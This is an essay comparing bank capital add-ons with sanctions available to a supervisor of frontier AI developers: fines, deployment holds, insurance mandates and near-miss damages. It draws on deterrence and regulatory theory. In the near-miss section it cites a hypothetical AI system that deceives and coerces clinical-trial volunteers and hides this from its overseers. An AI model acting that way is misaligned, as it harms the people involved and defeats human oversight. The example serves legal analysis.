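# Sanctions an AI safety supervisor could use in place of bank capital requirements

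## What a capital add-on does and why AI developers cannot be given one

A bank supervisor is a public authority that watches particular banks continuously and has discretion over how to respond to what it finds. If it finds that a bank manages its risks badly, it can order the bank to hold a capital add-on, which is shareholder-funded capital beyond what the ordinary rules require, until the bank fixes the weakness. The supervisor can do this without going to court or waiting for a crisis or for anyone to be harmed.

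Some governments have begun to regulate frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. A supervisor of those companies could expect to find similar weaknesses, such as safety staff without authority or warnings that never reach the board. It could not respond with a capital add-on, because AI developers have no capital requirement to raise. It would have to use licence conditions, fines, holds on the release of models, limits on computing power, orders to change how a company governs itself, or the removal of executives. How well any of these sanctions works depends partly on its bite, meaning how much the firm loses from it compared with what the firm gains by not complying. It also depends on credibility, the firm's estimate of the chance that the supervisor will impose the sanction and keep it in place. Credibility is a particular worry with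 AI developers because they are often very rich and their governments may treat them as national champions, firms whose success is a national interest.

### How the capital ratio works

Most of the money a bank lends comes from debt, mainly deposits and bonds, which the bank must repay. The rest is capital, which shareholders paid in or the bank kept from past profits, and which it does not have to repay. When a borrower defaults, the loss comes out of capital first. Depositors lose nothing until the capital runs out, which is why supervisors require banks to hold a minimum amount of it.

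They express the minimum as a ratio. A mortgage on a house is safer than an unsecured loan to a new business, so supervisors do not compare capital with a bank's plain total of loans. They multiply each asset by a risk weight and add up the results. A mortgage of A$500,000 with a weight of 40 percent counts as A$200,000, while a business loan of the same size with a weight of 100 percent counts in full. The total is the bank's risk-weighted assets. The ratio that investors watch most closely uses the strongest form of capital, common equity tier 1 (CET1):

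CET1 ratio = CET1 capital ÷ risk-weighted assets

A bank with A$10 billion of CET1 capital and A$100 billion of risk-weighted assets has a CET1 ratio of 10 percent. Bankers quote changes to that ratio in basis points, which are hundredths of a percentage point.

Banks also lose money through fraud, failed computer systems and misconduct by staff, and they must hold capital against this "operational risk". The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), which supervises the country's banks and insurers, places its add-ons for poor risk management in this category. An add-on is an amount of required capital, so to include it in the ratio, the rules convert it into risk-weighted assets by multiplying it by 12.5 (the inverse of the 8 percent international minimum for total capital). When APRA imposed A$1 billion on Commonwealth Bank in 2018, *Commonwealth Bank hit by A$1bn op risk add-on*,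 in the trade publication Risk.net, equated the order to A$12.5 billion of extra risk-weighted assets. By Risk.net's figures, this increase in the denominator lowered the bank's CET1 ratio by 27 basis points, to 9.8 percent, although the bank had lost no money. Those figures imply risk-weighted assets of about A$450 billion before the order, so Commonwealth Bank would have needed roughly A$1.25 billion of new equity to restore its old ratio.

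### From finding to release

Commonwealth Bank went through every stage of this process. In August 2017, after a run of damaging incidents, APRA announced an inquiry by three outsiders into the bank's governance, culture and accountability. APRA (2018) published their report on 1 May 2018. The panel concluded that the bank's "continued financial success dulled the senses of the institution". It found that board committees had not challenged management enough, executives were not clearly responsible for key risks, and the framework for operational risk worked better on paper than in practice. It also found that harm to customers had little effect on senior managers' pay. APRA said at the same time that the bank was well capitalised and financially sound.

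When the report came out, APRA imposed an A$1 billion add-on, to last until the bank had dealt with the recommendations to APRA's satisfaction. APRA also accepted an enforceable undertaking, a written promise from a bank that APRA can ask a court to enforce. Commonwealth Bank's *Enforceable Undertaking* (2018) was given under section 18A of the Banking Act 1959, and its recitals describe it as the bank's own offer. Its terms, which Commonwealth Bank (2018) announced to investors, gave the bank 60 days to agree a remediation plan with APRA. The plan had to respond to each recommendation, with a timeline and an accountable executive for each action. An independent reviewer, subject to APRA's approval, would report to APRA every three months. APRA approved the plan on 29 June 2018 and halved the add-on on 20 November 2020, according to Commonwealth Bank (2021), and the bank had finished the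 remedial work by the end of September 2021.

APRA then asked the boards of 36 banks, insurers and pension funds whether they had the same weaknesses, and many did. In July 2019 APRA (2019) imposed add-ons of A$500 million each on Westpac, National Australia Bank and the Australia and New Zealand Banking Group (ANZ), based largely on their self-assessments. If a supervisor does this too often, later self-assessments may be less frank. Westpac received a second A$500 million add-on that December, and after an APRA investigation it gave an undertaking of its own in December 2020. APRA released half of Westpac's A$1 billion total in July 2024 and kept the rest in place while it checked that the improvements had lasted. APRA (2025) removed the remaining A$500 million on 15 October 2025, more than six years after the first order.

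APRA's action against the much smaller Bendigo and Adelaide Bank began with a single branch. The consultancy Deloitte had reviewed suspected money laundering there and found significant deficiencies in how the bank handled that risk. In December 2025 APRA announced a A$50 million add-on and ordered a root-cause analysis across the whole bank because it suspected wider problems. Bendigo Bank's *APRA capital charge and AUSTRAC investigation* (2025) put the effect at about 17 basis points from 1 January 2026, against a capital ratio of 11.19 percent. The effect on ANZ, a far larger bank, of an add-on ten times the size was almost the same. ANZ's *APRA to apply additional operational risk capital requirement* (2019) put the effect of that A$500 million add-on at 18 basis points.

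Deloitte confirmed the suspicion, finding weaknesses across the organisation that had persisted despite several years of attempts to fix them. On 18 August 2026, APRA (2026) attached conditions to Bendigo's licence that require a rectification programme, an independent assurer and a formal attestation by the board. APRA also kept the add-on in place.

### Six years of ANZ

ANZ's experience casts doubt on whether capital add-ons work. APRA imposed an add-on of A$500 million in 2019 and raised it to A$750 million in 2024, after problems with employee conduct and risk management emerged in the bank's markets business. In April 2025 it raised the add-on to A$1 billion and accepted a court-enforceable undertaking (APRA, 2025). In its *Independent Review of Australia and New Zealand Bank's Root Cause Remediation Plan* (2026), Promontory, the consultancy that now checks the remediation, traces the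 weaknesses to ANZ's self-assessment of 2018. APRA approved the current plan on 7 November 2025 (ANZ, 2026), and ANZ expects the work to take three to four years, according to its *Root Cause Analysis Summary* (2025). On that schedule, some of the weaknesses will be more than ten years old when the bank finishes.

A rough calculation helps to explain the delay. Suppose equity costs a bank 8 percentage points a year more than the debt it replaces. Then A$1 billion of extra equity costs

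A$1 billion × 0.08 = A$80 million a year.

ANZ made a cash profit of A$7.6 billion in its 2026 financial year, according to The New Daily's *ANZ's cash profit soars to $7.6 billion* (2026), so the full add-on costs it about 1 percent of profit. On the same assumption, the smaller add-ons cost ANZ a total of roughly A$230 million between September 2019 and April 2025. If anything, the 8 points are too high, because a bank with more equity is safer and its investors should accept lower returns.

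A bank could instead keep its equity unchanged and lend less. At a target ratio of 10 percent, A$1 billion of equity supports A$10 billion of risk-weighted assets, which is A$10 billion of business loans at full weight or A$25 billion of mortgages at a weight of 40 percent. Giving up that much lending would be a serious loss of business for a bank close to its minimum, but ANZ was far above its minimum. On an investor call in April 2025, its chairman described the latest A$250 million as effectively five basis points (ANZ, 2025).

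On the same call, the chief executive, Shayne Elliott, put ANZ's existing spending on this kind of risk at well over A$100 million a year. The add-on had cost perhaps A$40 million a year for most of the time it applied. A bank comparing only those two figures would keep the add-on and skip the repairs. The gap is proportionally wider at Bendigo, where A$50 million of equity costs about A$4 million a year on the same assumption. Bendigo Bank's *Regulatory matters and a summary of unaudited FY26 results* (2026) estimates that the repairs will cost A$70 million over about three years.

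So the cost of the capital cannot be what makes banks act, at least when add-ons are this small. Banks probably act partly because they are embarrassed, fear something worse, and dislike having to explain the order to investors every half-year. ANZ's chairman promised shareholders to get the add-on removed as quickly as possible. Yet for years these pressures were evidently not enough. ANZ concedes in its own summary of the root causes that its investment in managing these risks had "until recently" been limited compared with its peers, and that period covers most of the time the add-on has been in place. An analyst from JPMorgan asked, "Why not go harder?" when the bank told investors that the new undertaking would have no material effect on costs.

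Some of the growth in the add-on may reflect APRA raising its standard, or learning more, rather than a lack of progress at ANZ. ANZ's average yearly losses from non-financial risk had fallen by more than 60 percent, to about A$65 million. In 2019 the add-on was to last until ANZ had completed the improvements in its own roadmap, but by 2025 APRA had decided that completing the existing programme would not be enough.

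The comparison with the other banks suggests that the undertaking matters at least as much as the capital. Commonwealth Bank had a binding plan, with dates and an outside reviewer, from the start, and had half its add-on removed in two and a half years. Westpac had a plan from the second year, while ANZ went more than five years without one. The comparison is not conclusive, because it covers only three banks with different problems. The outside reviewer is also a weaker safeguard than it sounds. Capital Brief reported that ANZ had also hired Promontory in 2022, and that the firm gave positive reports on the bank's progress during a bond-trading scandal. Promontory did report problems in 2026, rating the programme's status amber and one of its seven workstreams red, though it judged the programme on track overall.

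ANZ had little reason to doubt that APRA would keep the add-on in place, since APRA kept it and then doubled it. But the add-on was too weak a penalty, because a bank that earns billions could afford it.

### What a substitute should match

Even a weak add-on has qualities that a supervisor would want in any replacement:

- A supervisor can choose almost any size. APRA's orders have run from A$50 million to A$1 billion, and it has raised and lowered them in steps.
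- It is reversible. The money stays in the bank and still belongs to the shareholders, so a supervisor that has overreacted can undo most of the damage.
- It is quick. ING's Australian bank told APRA in July 2026 that it had overstated a key measure of its liquidity for years. By 3 September APRA had imposed a A$50 million add-on, a higher liquidity minimum and new licence conditions, as described by Martin (2026), in *APRA slaps ING with capital add-on over liquidity failures*.
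- It lasts until the fault is gone, and costs the bank something every year until then. Macquarie Bank still carries A$500 million from 2021, according to Martin (2026), in *Macquarie faces $100m overlay after capital miscalculation breach*, and its parent group received a further A$100 million in November 2026.
- The supervisor does not have to prove a breach of law. It has to be dissatisfied, and to give reasons.
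- It does customers little or no harm. Cards and accounts work as before and deposits are slightly safer, though a bank may pass some of the cost on to borrowers.

A fine against Bendigo shows how much faster a supervisor can act when it does not have to prove a breach. Attackers struck the bank's online systems in March 2023, and APRA's *Bendigo and Adelaide Bank admits to breaching its BEAR obligations* (2026) describes controls so poor that customers could set very weak passwords. APRA started proceedings in the Federal Court on 10 August 2026, after the bank had admitted the breaches and agreed to an A$8 million penalty (Beaton, Murray and colleagues, 2026, *APRA v Bendigo and Adelaide Bank*). The court ordered the penalty that November (Wood, 2026, *Regulator warns insurers after $8 million Bendigo Bank cyber penalty*), more than three and a half years after the attack, even though the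 bank did not contest the case. The add-on took effect about five weeks after the bank disclosed its money-laundering deficiencies.

A sanction is more credible when it does not harm the firm's customers. APRA could leave ANZ's add-on in place for years partly because no customer had cause to complain about it. A sanction that cuts the public off from a service it relies on may hurt the firm far more, but the supervisor will hesitate to use it, and the firm will know that.

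### Why the tool does not carry over

No general rule tells an AI developer what share of its funding must come from shareholders, so an order to hold more has no baseline to add to. A legislature could write such a rule, but it would also need an equivalent of risk-weighted assets, which would be harder to devise. Banks can use long records of defaults to judge which kinds of loan are riskier. Nobody has a comparable record for turning a model's capabilities, or a developer's careless testing, into a sum of money. APRA's add-ons are round numbers that look more like judgement than calculation, but APRA added them to a ratio that banks already had to meet and analysts already followed. An add-on also hurts a bank because banks run mostly on debt, and equity costs more. The same order might barely affect a developer that raises most of its money by selling shares.

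The losses also fall on different people. If a bank lends badly, its shareholders lose first, and capital measures how much they can lose before anyone else does. A dangerous model could injure people who never bought anything from its developer, and none of that harm would appear in the developer's accounts unless a court made it pay.

Equity would not absorb a catastrophe either. Enough capital can cover a bank's losses because they are financial, but it cannot make up for mass deaths from a weapon that someone built with a model's help. Much of a successful developer's market value is also expected future profit, which could disappear on the day the claims arrived. Compulsory insurance and bonds would make a developer set money aside for harm in advance, but they have the same limit for the most extreme harms.

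But in the Australian cases, APRA used the capital rules mainly to put pressure on management, not to build a cushion against losses. It called Commonwealth Bank, ANZ and Bendigo financially sound in the same announcements that imposed or raised their add-ons. Although an AI supervisor can do without the cushion, it needs another way to put pressure on management.

### Supervision of AI developers

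Peter Wills makes the fullest argument for such a supervisor in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, written for the research organisation GovAI. He defines supervision as strong powers to gather information combined with discretionary authority to act on it. Supervisors can read internal documents, observe meetings and interview employees at all levels, outside the normal investigation process. They can then respond with informal advice, a required change or formal enforcement. The work needs staff who know one firm well. In 2014 the US Federal Reserve kept teams of 15 to 20 people on each of the eight largest bank holding companies. Such staffing is expensive, and is feasible for AI mainly because so few companies work at the frontier.

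For AI, Wills would start by legally prohibiting developers from training a frontier model with more than a set amount of computing power unless they submitted to supervision. Developers under supervision would report regularly on their activities, safety measures and test results, and the supervisor could ask for more. The supervisor could thus learn about unannounced capabilities and how developers used their own models internally. Wills argues for discretion because fixed rules would soon be out of date in such a fast-moving field, and because many of the gravest risks are still speculative. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, likewise want the law to cover large developers instead of particular models or uses. A capital add-on similarly applies to an institution because of how it is run.

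Wills lists several risks of giving supervisors discretion. They may defer to companies that can offer them much higher salaries, act arbitrarily, or expand beyond their remit. Their access to company secrets also makes them a target for hackers. *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, the academic article behind the post, therefore reserves supervision for fields where no other kind of regulation would work and where the goal outweighs the danger of giving officials so much latitude. It concludes that frontier AI meets both conditions.

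Supervisory measures for AI range from advice to the severe powers Wills proposes, which include delaying deployments, requiring modifications to systems and, in extreme cases, revoking licences. Bank supervisors use the capital add-on for cases in between, where a firm is plainly deficient but nobody wants to close it. Six sanctions could serve that purpose for AI. A licence condition attaches a duty or limit to a firm's permission to operate, and a breach puts the permission at risk. A fine takes money from the firm, normally once and after a proven or admitted breach. A deployment hold delays, suspends or reverses the release or use of a model. A compute limit caps the computing power a developer may use, in total or for one training run, much as some bank supervisors have capped a troubled bank's assets. A governance order requires changes to a firm's board, committees, reporting lines,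 pay or outside monitoring; ANZ's undertaking, which includes the repairs in executives' pay scorecards, is close to one. A removal order takes a named person out of a post or bars them from the industry.

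## Deterrence theory and the believable threat

How much a developer fears any of these sanctions depends on what its managers expect to happen if they ignore the supervisor. *Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1974, first published in 1968) sets out economists' standard model of this kind of choice, which assumes that people break the law when they expect to gain more from it than from any other use of their time and money. Becker's evidence came from felonies such as robbery and car theft, but he meant the model to cover tax evasion and white-collar crime too. It should fit a company at least as well, since companies employ people to weigh costs against gains.

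### Becker's model

Suppose that an offence brings a gain G, that the authorities catch and punish the offender with probability p, and that the punishment costs the offender S. For someone who neither likes nor dislikes risk, the punishment deters if

p × S > G

A 10 percent chance of a $1,000 fine deters as much as a certain fine of $100. Catching offenders takes inspectors and courts, while a bigger fine costs almost nothing extra to collect, so the cheapest policy would seem to be catching very few offenders and punishing them very severely.

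Becker derives that result but gives reasons not to go that far. Judges and juries may refuse to convict if the punishment is very severe, so raising S can lower p. A supervisor's staff may likewise look for reasons not to find a breach if the only penalty is closing the company.

Deterrence also depends on offenders' attitudes to risk. In the model, offenders who enjoy risk respond more to a higher chance of punishment than to an equally large increase in its severity, and the crime statistics Becker cites usually show that pattern. Those statistics may not carry over to companies. But founders of AI companies are unlikely to be unusually cautious, and *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists overconfidence among the industry's problems. If that is right, a supervisor may gain more from better inspection than from a higher maximum fine.

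Punishments also differ in what they cost everyone else. A fine moves money from the offender to the public, so apart from the cost of collection society loses nothing. Prison takes away the offender's freedom and also charges taxpayers for guards and buildings. Becker captures the difference with a coefficient, b:

cost to society = b × cost to the offender

The ratio of society's net loss from a punishment to the offender's loss, b, is about zero for fines and more than one for prison. A capital add-on is close to a fine by this measure. A deployment hold is more like prison, because users lose the product while the firm loses the sales.

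Becker argues that, if the authorities catch every offender, a fine should equal the harm the offence does plus the cost of catching the offender. A firm would then offend only when its gain was larger than the damage. This works badly when the possible damage is more than the firm could ever pay.

### When a firm cannot pay

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses the case of parties who cannot pay in full for the harm they cause. Someone with $30,000 will treat a liability of $100,000 like one of $30,000, because $30,000 is the most they can lose. An electric utility with assets of $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses, and might then spend too little on safety.

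The mathematics is short. Let x be what a firm spends on care, p(x) the probability of an accident, which falls as x rises, h the harm an accident would do, and y the firm's assets. The best level of care for society minimises

x + p(x) × h

but a firm whose assets are smaller than the harm minimises

x + p(x) × y

Suppose a $500 million safety programme would cut the chance of a $100 billion disaster by one percentage point. The programme would save society $1 billion on average, so it is worth having. A developer with $20 billion of assets would save only $200 million in expected liability, so it would skip the programme.

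Whether a frontier AI developer is judgment-proof depends on the developer and the size of the disaster. Trout tested developers against a liability of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers would cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay it. Trout thought that many of the start-ups could not, and was unsure about OpenAI and Anthropic, which might be able to raise the money from investors. Trout used figures from the first half of 2025, when investors valued Anthropic at about $60 billion. The leading start-ups have become much richer since then, but probably no developer could pay in full for a disaster costing $1 trillion.

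The same limit applies to fines, since a supervisor cannot collect more than a firm has. This hardly matters for the richest developers, because the law will usually cap a fine far below their assets. The judgment-proof problem is mainly a reason not to rely on lawsuits after a catastrophe.

### Minimum assets and compulsory insurance

A minimum asset requirement is the closest to a bank capital rule of the remedies that economists and lawyers have proposed. It bars a firm from a dangerous activity unless the firm owns enough to pay for some of the harm. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, finds that the rule helps by keeping out the poorest firms, which would be the most careless, but that it also keeps out some firms whose activity would do more good than harm. In his basic model, the rule does not make the remaining firms more careful, although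 he notes other work in which owners respond by putting more of their own money at risk and then take more care.

Trout asks whether Sam Altman of OpenAI or Elon Musk of xAI would act much differently under what amounts to a capital requirement for AI, with their companies having to hold $20 billion in cash at all times, or even $80 billion. Trout's gut feeling is that they would not, because they care more about the race for market share. That intuition may underrate how badly a developer wants the cash for chips, but ANZ lived comfortably with its add-on for a long time, which suggests the same conclusion. A fixed requirement would also lack the flexibility that let APRA use its add-ons to put pressure on management.

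Compulsory insurance can supply some of the pressure to be careful through its premium. Shavell imagines a person with $100,000 who has a 1 percent chance of causing $1 million of harm. Without insurance, this person expects to pay $1,000. If the law requires $500,000 of cover, a fair premium is $5,000. Cutting the chance of an accident by a tenth of a percentage point then saves $500 in premium, compared with $100 in expected liability without insurance. This assumes the insurer can see how careful its customer is. If it cannot, insurance makes people less careful because someone else pays for the accident. A minimum asset requirement may then work better.

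Much therefore depends on whether insurers could judge the safety of an AI developer. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, doubt it, because insurers have had more than two decades to learn to judge cybersecurity and mostly have not. Insurers assess customers by questionnaire, partly because a more intrusive insurer would lose business to its competitors. Most premiums depend on a company's revenue or sector, so better security earns little or no discount. Insurers also failed to foresee the wave of ransomware in 2019 and 2020, and then doubled or tripled many premiums. Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI safety to be even harder to judge, because there are few past incidents to learn from and little agreement on which safeguards work.

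Trout accepts that ordinary insurance would not work. He proposes a legal mandate, limited to catastrophes, that pushes the few large developers into a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, which its policyholders own. The mandate would bar developers from insuring themselves through a subsidiary. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) also favours a mutual, on the grounds that it could fund safety research that no single company wants to pay for while staying independent enough of each member to act as a check. Members would have a reason to watch one another, since each would help pay for the others' disasters. Large American law firms run such mutuals despite competing fiercely, as Oxford Law Blogs (2025) points out in support of a related scheme for shared liability. However, law firms have long records of malpractice claims to work from, and AI developers would have to show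 their most valuable secrets to an insurer that their rivals partly own. Trout also has a professional interest in the idea because he works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company.

An insurance mandate is fairly close to a capital requirement if the required cover can change. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, would make the required cover grow with a model's dangerous capabilities. A developer that could not find an affordable policy could deploy the model only if its investors supplied "enough excess capital to self-insure", which amounts to a capital requirement. If a supervisor could also demand more cover from a badly run developer, that power would be very like a capital add-on. Weil's version, however, leaves the judgement about safety largely to the insurer.

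### Catastrophe bonds

Insurers use catastrophe bonds to pass on the risk of hurricanes and earthquakes. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes similar bonds for AI. Investors put money into a separate legal entity, which keeps it in safe assets, and the developer pays them a high yearly return. If a defined catastrophe happens, the entity uses the money to pay for the damage and the investors lose it. The return would be higher for developers with poor scores on an independent safety index, and a regulator could require developers to issue a minimum amount of bonds to get a licence.

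The money exists before the disaster, as capital does. But it belongs to outside investors, so the developer's own shareholders lose only the yearly payment, and the proposal's figures for that are small. It assumes an expected loss of 2 percent a year and a premium for uncertainty of four to six times that:

2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14% a year

Five developers paying about $10 million each could support $350 million to $500 million of bonds. A payment of $10 million is trivial for a leading developer, and management would hardly notice even if a bad safety score doubled it. For the payment to reach $2 billion a year at the 14 percent rate, one developer would need about $14 billion of bonds, several times what the proposal expects the whole market to reach within years.

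*AI Risk Bonds* (Papyshev, Chan and Migliorini, 2026) proposes a similar instrument for the less extreme risks of current systems. Both instruments require someone to measure how safe each developer is, and bond investors are no better placed to do this than insurers. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* concludes that bonds cannot replace standard-setting, underwriting and auditing. A supervisor with access to the companies could do much of that work, but might then prefer to act on its findings directly.

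### Damages for near misses

Weil's main proposal is that courts charge developers for catastrophes that nearly happened. A developer could not pay for the damage from an actual catastrophe, so courts would make it pay when one of its systems causes a smaller harm that could easily have been much worse.

Weil imagines an AI system running a clinical trial. It cannot recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people, and hides this from its human overseers. A hundred participants suffer $100,000 of harm each, or $10 million in total. The court also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk was

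0.002 × $1 trillion = $2 billion

so each participant receives $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

American courts now award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and they dislike awards that are a large multiple of the actual harm. Here the multiple is 200. Somebody would also have to estimate the 0.2 percent. Weil replies that every regulator has to make a similar estimate, at least implicitly, and earlier, before a failure of the system has provided evidence. This is a fair point against the view that supervision avoids the problem.

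A harder objection is that the threat works only if developers expect near misses. If the first serious failure is likely to be the catastrophe itself, courts will have no earlier case in which to punish the developer. Developers might also learn to prevent small, embarrassing failures without reducing the large risk. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil accepts both points. He responds to the second by arguing that damages should depend heavily on how much precautions against the small harm would also have reduced the large risk.

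Of all these remedies, near-miss damages are the least like a capital requirement. They don't require the firm to set money aside, they depend on an injured person and a lawsuit, and they may arrive years late. But like a capital add-on, they make the firm pay for running a risk before the worst has happened.

Weil would also hold developers strictly liable, meaning that victims would not have to prove carelessness. Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, has published a model bill that would do the same, arguing that victims cannot prove negligence when the evidence is inside the developers' labs. But in Shavell's analysis, a firm that cannot pay in full has a stronger incentive to take care under a negligence rule, because proper care frees it from liability altogether, whereas under strict liability care only makes an accident less likely. If courts could use a supervisor's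 files, negligence would be easier to prove and the case for strict liability somewhat weaker.

### The enforcement pyramid

Becker's model treats punishment as a single event, but supervisors deal with the same firms for years and can respond in stages. The enforcement pyramid, which Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite set out in 1992, is arguably the most influential recent model of how to do this, according to *Consequences of Tit‐for‐Tat Enforcement*. Braithwaite's earlier paper, *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy*, describes a typical pyramid. The regulator begins with persuasion. If the firm does not respond, the regulator sends a warning letter, then imposes civil fines, prosecutes, suspends the firm's licence, and finally revokes it. If the firm starts to cooperate, the regulator eases off. The width of the pyramid at each step shows how often the regulator uses that step, so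 persuasion is at the base and revocation is at the tip.

Braithwaite has several reasons for starting gently. Most companies obey most laws simply because they are laws, and treating them as crooks destroys that goodwill. Punishment is expensive, and a mining inspectorate that prosecutes every violation will spend its time in court instead of in the mines. Heavy punishment also leads an industry to look for loopholes. Where technology changes too quickly for detailed rules to keep up, as it plainly does in AI, a regulator has to rely more on persuasion.

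Persuasion works on uncooperative firms only because they know sanctions can follow. Yet Braithwaite argues that a regulator with one enormous sanction is in a weak position. A broadcasting regulator whose only real power is to take a television station off the air will almost never use it, because the public would not tolerate a shutdown, and the station's managers know this. A regulator with several smaller sanctions can pick one that fits the offence, so its threats are easier to believe.

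Braithwaite and his colleagues studied 96 Australian regulators and found a group, which Braithwaite calls "Benign Big Guns", that had huge powers but hardly ever used them. One was the Reserve Bank, which supervised Australia's banks before APRA existed and had the power to take them over. Another was the Broadcasting Tribunal, whose inclusion seems to conflict with his own warning about taking stations off the air. The study could not measure whether these regulators got better results than the others, and Braithwaite presents the idea that big guns make persuasion work as speculation.

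An AI supervisor that could only write letters and revoke licences would have no sanction in the middle of the enforcement pyramid, where bank supervisors have the capital add-on, so a developer could safely ignore the letters.

Critics object to the pyramid on several grounds. Baldwin and Black (2007), in *Really responsive regulation*, argue that regulators should respond to much more than a firm's attitude, including how the firm thinks and operates and how well the regulatory regime itself is performing. This criticism is relevant to AI because a developer may fail to make a model safe when nobody yet knows how. More severe punishment will not produce the missing knowledge, though it could still induce the developer to wait.

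Starting at the bottom of the pyramid is also risky if a firm's first serious failure could be a disaster. Some regulators have reversed the order. Regulatory Frontlines' *Responsive regulation (3)* (2020) describes officials who enforced new energy-efficiency rules strictly at first and became more flexible once they knew which firms were willing to comply. An AI supervisor could do the same by delaying a new model's release until it had seen the test results. Braithwaite's theory allows this. The paper says different fields need different pyramids, and a later summary by Braithwaite, in *Responsive regulation*, describes starting low as a presumption.

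Severe sanctions are also expensive and need a capable state, as Braithwaite (2005) concedes in an essay about developing countries. Many rich countries may have similar difficulty sanctioning a leading AI developer. Braithwaite suggests that weak regulators facing powerful companies escalate by bringing in allies, which for AI could mean regulators in larger markets.

*Limits on Violence; Limits on Responsive Regulatory Theory* challenges the "big gun" part of the theory more directly. It cites research showing that nonviolent resistance to governments succeeds twice as often as armed struggle, and that a violent wing makes a peaceful movement less effective. So a severe last resort does not always help persuasion. But revoking a company's licence is not much like taking up arms, and the research probably has little bearing on regulating businesses.

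### A worked example

The following numbers are invented, to show how the pieces fit together. A developer has a new model that would earn it $20 million a day. It has promised the supervisor to finish a set of safety tests first, and these will take another 100 days. Releasing the model now would gain it

100 × $20 million = $2 billion

Suppose the supervisor can fine the developer up to 3 percent of its yearly revenue, the ceiling in the EU's AI Act for developers of general-purpose models. If revenue is $60 billion, the largest fine is $1.8 billion. A violation that earns the developer $2 billion then leaves it $200 million ahead, even if it is certain to be caught and to pay in full.

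Now suppose that the supervisor can take the model off the market for 200 days. This costs the developer $4 billion, so it deters if the chance of detection is greater than one half. That assumes the developer is sure the supervisor will act on what it finds. If it is not sure, Becker's condition needs another term:

detection × credibility × cost of the sanction > gain

If the developer sees a 50 percent chance that the supervisor will carry out a threatened 200-day hold, the hold's expected cost is $2 billion even when detection is certain, and the developer breaks even on the violation.

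| Sanction | Cost if imposed | Detection | Credibility | Expected cost | Deters a $2 billion gain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum fine | $1.8 billion | 100% | 100% | $1.8 billion | No |
| 200-day hold | $4 billion | 60% | 100% | $2.4 billion | Yes |
| 200-day hold | $4 billion | 100% | 50% | $2 billion | Breaks even |
| 200-day hold | $4 billion | 60% | 50% | $1.2 billion | No |
| Maximum fine and 20-day hold | $2.2 billion | 100% | 100% | $2.2 billion | Yes |

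The last row suggests that a supervisor with good information does not need a very long hold. Adding a hold of a few weeks can be enough to deter a violation that a fine alone would not.

Holds have another advantage over fines. Both the gain and the cost of the hold are a number of days multiplied by the same $20 million, so the $20 million cancels out:

days of hold > days gained ÷ (detection × credibility)

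The supervisor can therefore set the length of a hold without knowing what the model earns. If the chance of detection and the credibility of the threat are both 50 percent, the hold has to last more than 400 days. A fine under a fixed cap becomes less adequate as the model becomes more valuable, while the loss from a hold grows with the model's value.

This calculation is too simple, and it may make the hold look stronger than it is. A day of being first may be worth far more than a later day of sales, in which case a hold of equal length does not take back the gain. The developer also loses less than $20 million a day if customers return to its previous model during the hold.

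### Would the supervisor go through with it?

So far the developer's estimate of credibility has come from nowhere. In practice it will come from looking at the supervisor's own position. A rational supervisor carries out a threat only if

harm avoided > cost to users + cost to the economy + cost to itself

where the last item includes lawsuits and political trouble.

Suppose that each day of the hold costs users and other businesses $30 million, or $6 billion over 200 days. The supervisor believes that the untested model has a 1 percent chance of causing $100 billion of harm, so the hold avoids $1 billion of harm on average. The supervisor will therefore not impose the hold, and a developer that can do the same calculation will not expect one.

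A 20-day hold would cost users and businesses only $600 million, so the supervisor might well impose one if 20 days were enough to make the model safe. But it would cost the developer $400 million, which is much less than the developer's $2 billion gain. To deter the developer without a fine, a hold would have to last more than 100 days and would cost users and businesses over $3 billion. The threat of such a hold would be believable only if the supervisor put the chance of disaster above 3 percent.

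In Becker's terms, the hold's b is too high. This is the ratio of a sanction's cost to society to its cost to the offender, and the hold costs society $50 million for every $20 million it costs the developer, so b is 2.5. A supervisor can lower b by acting before a model is released, when nobody has built a business on it and a hold costs outsiders much less than a later withdrawal would. The supervisor can also leave an older, safer model on sale, though this reduces the cost to the developer too.

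The supervisor should also consider how carrying out a threat could deter later breaches, even if doing so may seem pointless once the threat has failed and the developer has released the model. Only a handful of companies work at the frontier, and all of them will be watching. If a hold stops the next three breaches, the harm avoided could be several times larger than in this one case. A supervisor that considers later breaches will follow through more often, provided that its leaders expect to still be in office when those breaches would occur.

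### A UK proposal for the size of fines

A proposal written while the UK government was drafting legislation on frontier AI would cap fines at the estimated cost of the computing power used for the largest model the company has ever trained, whether or not the company released it. Turnover seemed a poor basis for the cap because Google DeepMind, for example, is a small part of a group with more than $300 billion in revenue. Within the cap, the fine would depend on how far the company had strayed from the law's requirements, and would be much harsher if it had ignored a relevant voluntary code and something had gone wrong.

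To calculate the cap, officials would multiply the amount of computing power each company had used by the lowest commercial price of computing power in the past year. The companies would have to report their usage themselves, so the proposal also calls for a way to check it.

In the worked example, the cap deters only if the largest training run cost more than $2 billion, even if the supervisor is certain to detect cheating and act on it. If the run cost $1 billion, the maximum fine is $1 billion and the developer still comes out $1 billion ahead by cheating, which is worse than under the 3 percent cap. If it cost $5 billion, the fine deters as long as the chance of detection times the chance that the supervisor acts is more than 40 percent. The basic weakness is that the cost of training a model has no fixed relation to what the developer gains by releasing it early. A developer that trained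 a very popular model cheaply would gain the most from cheating and face the smallest maximum fine. Using the lowest market price to calculate the training cost would lower the cap further.

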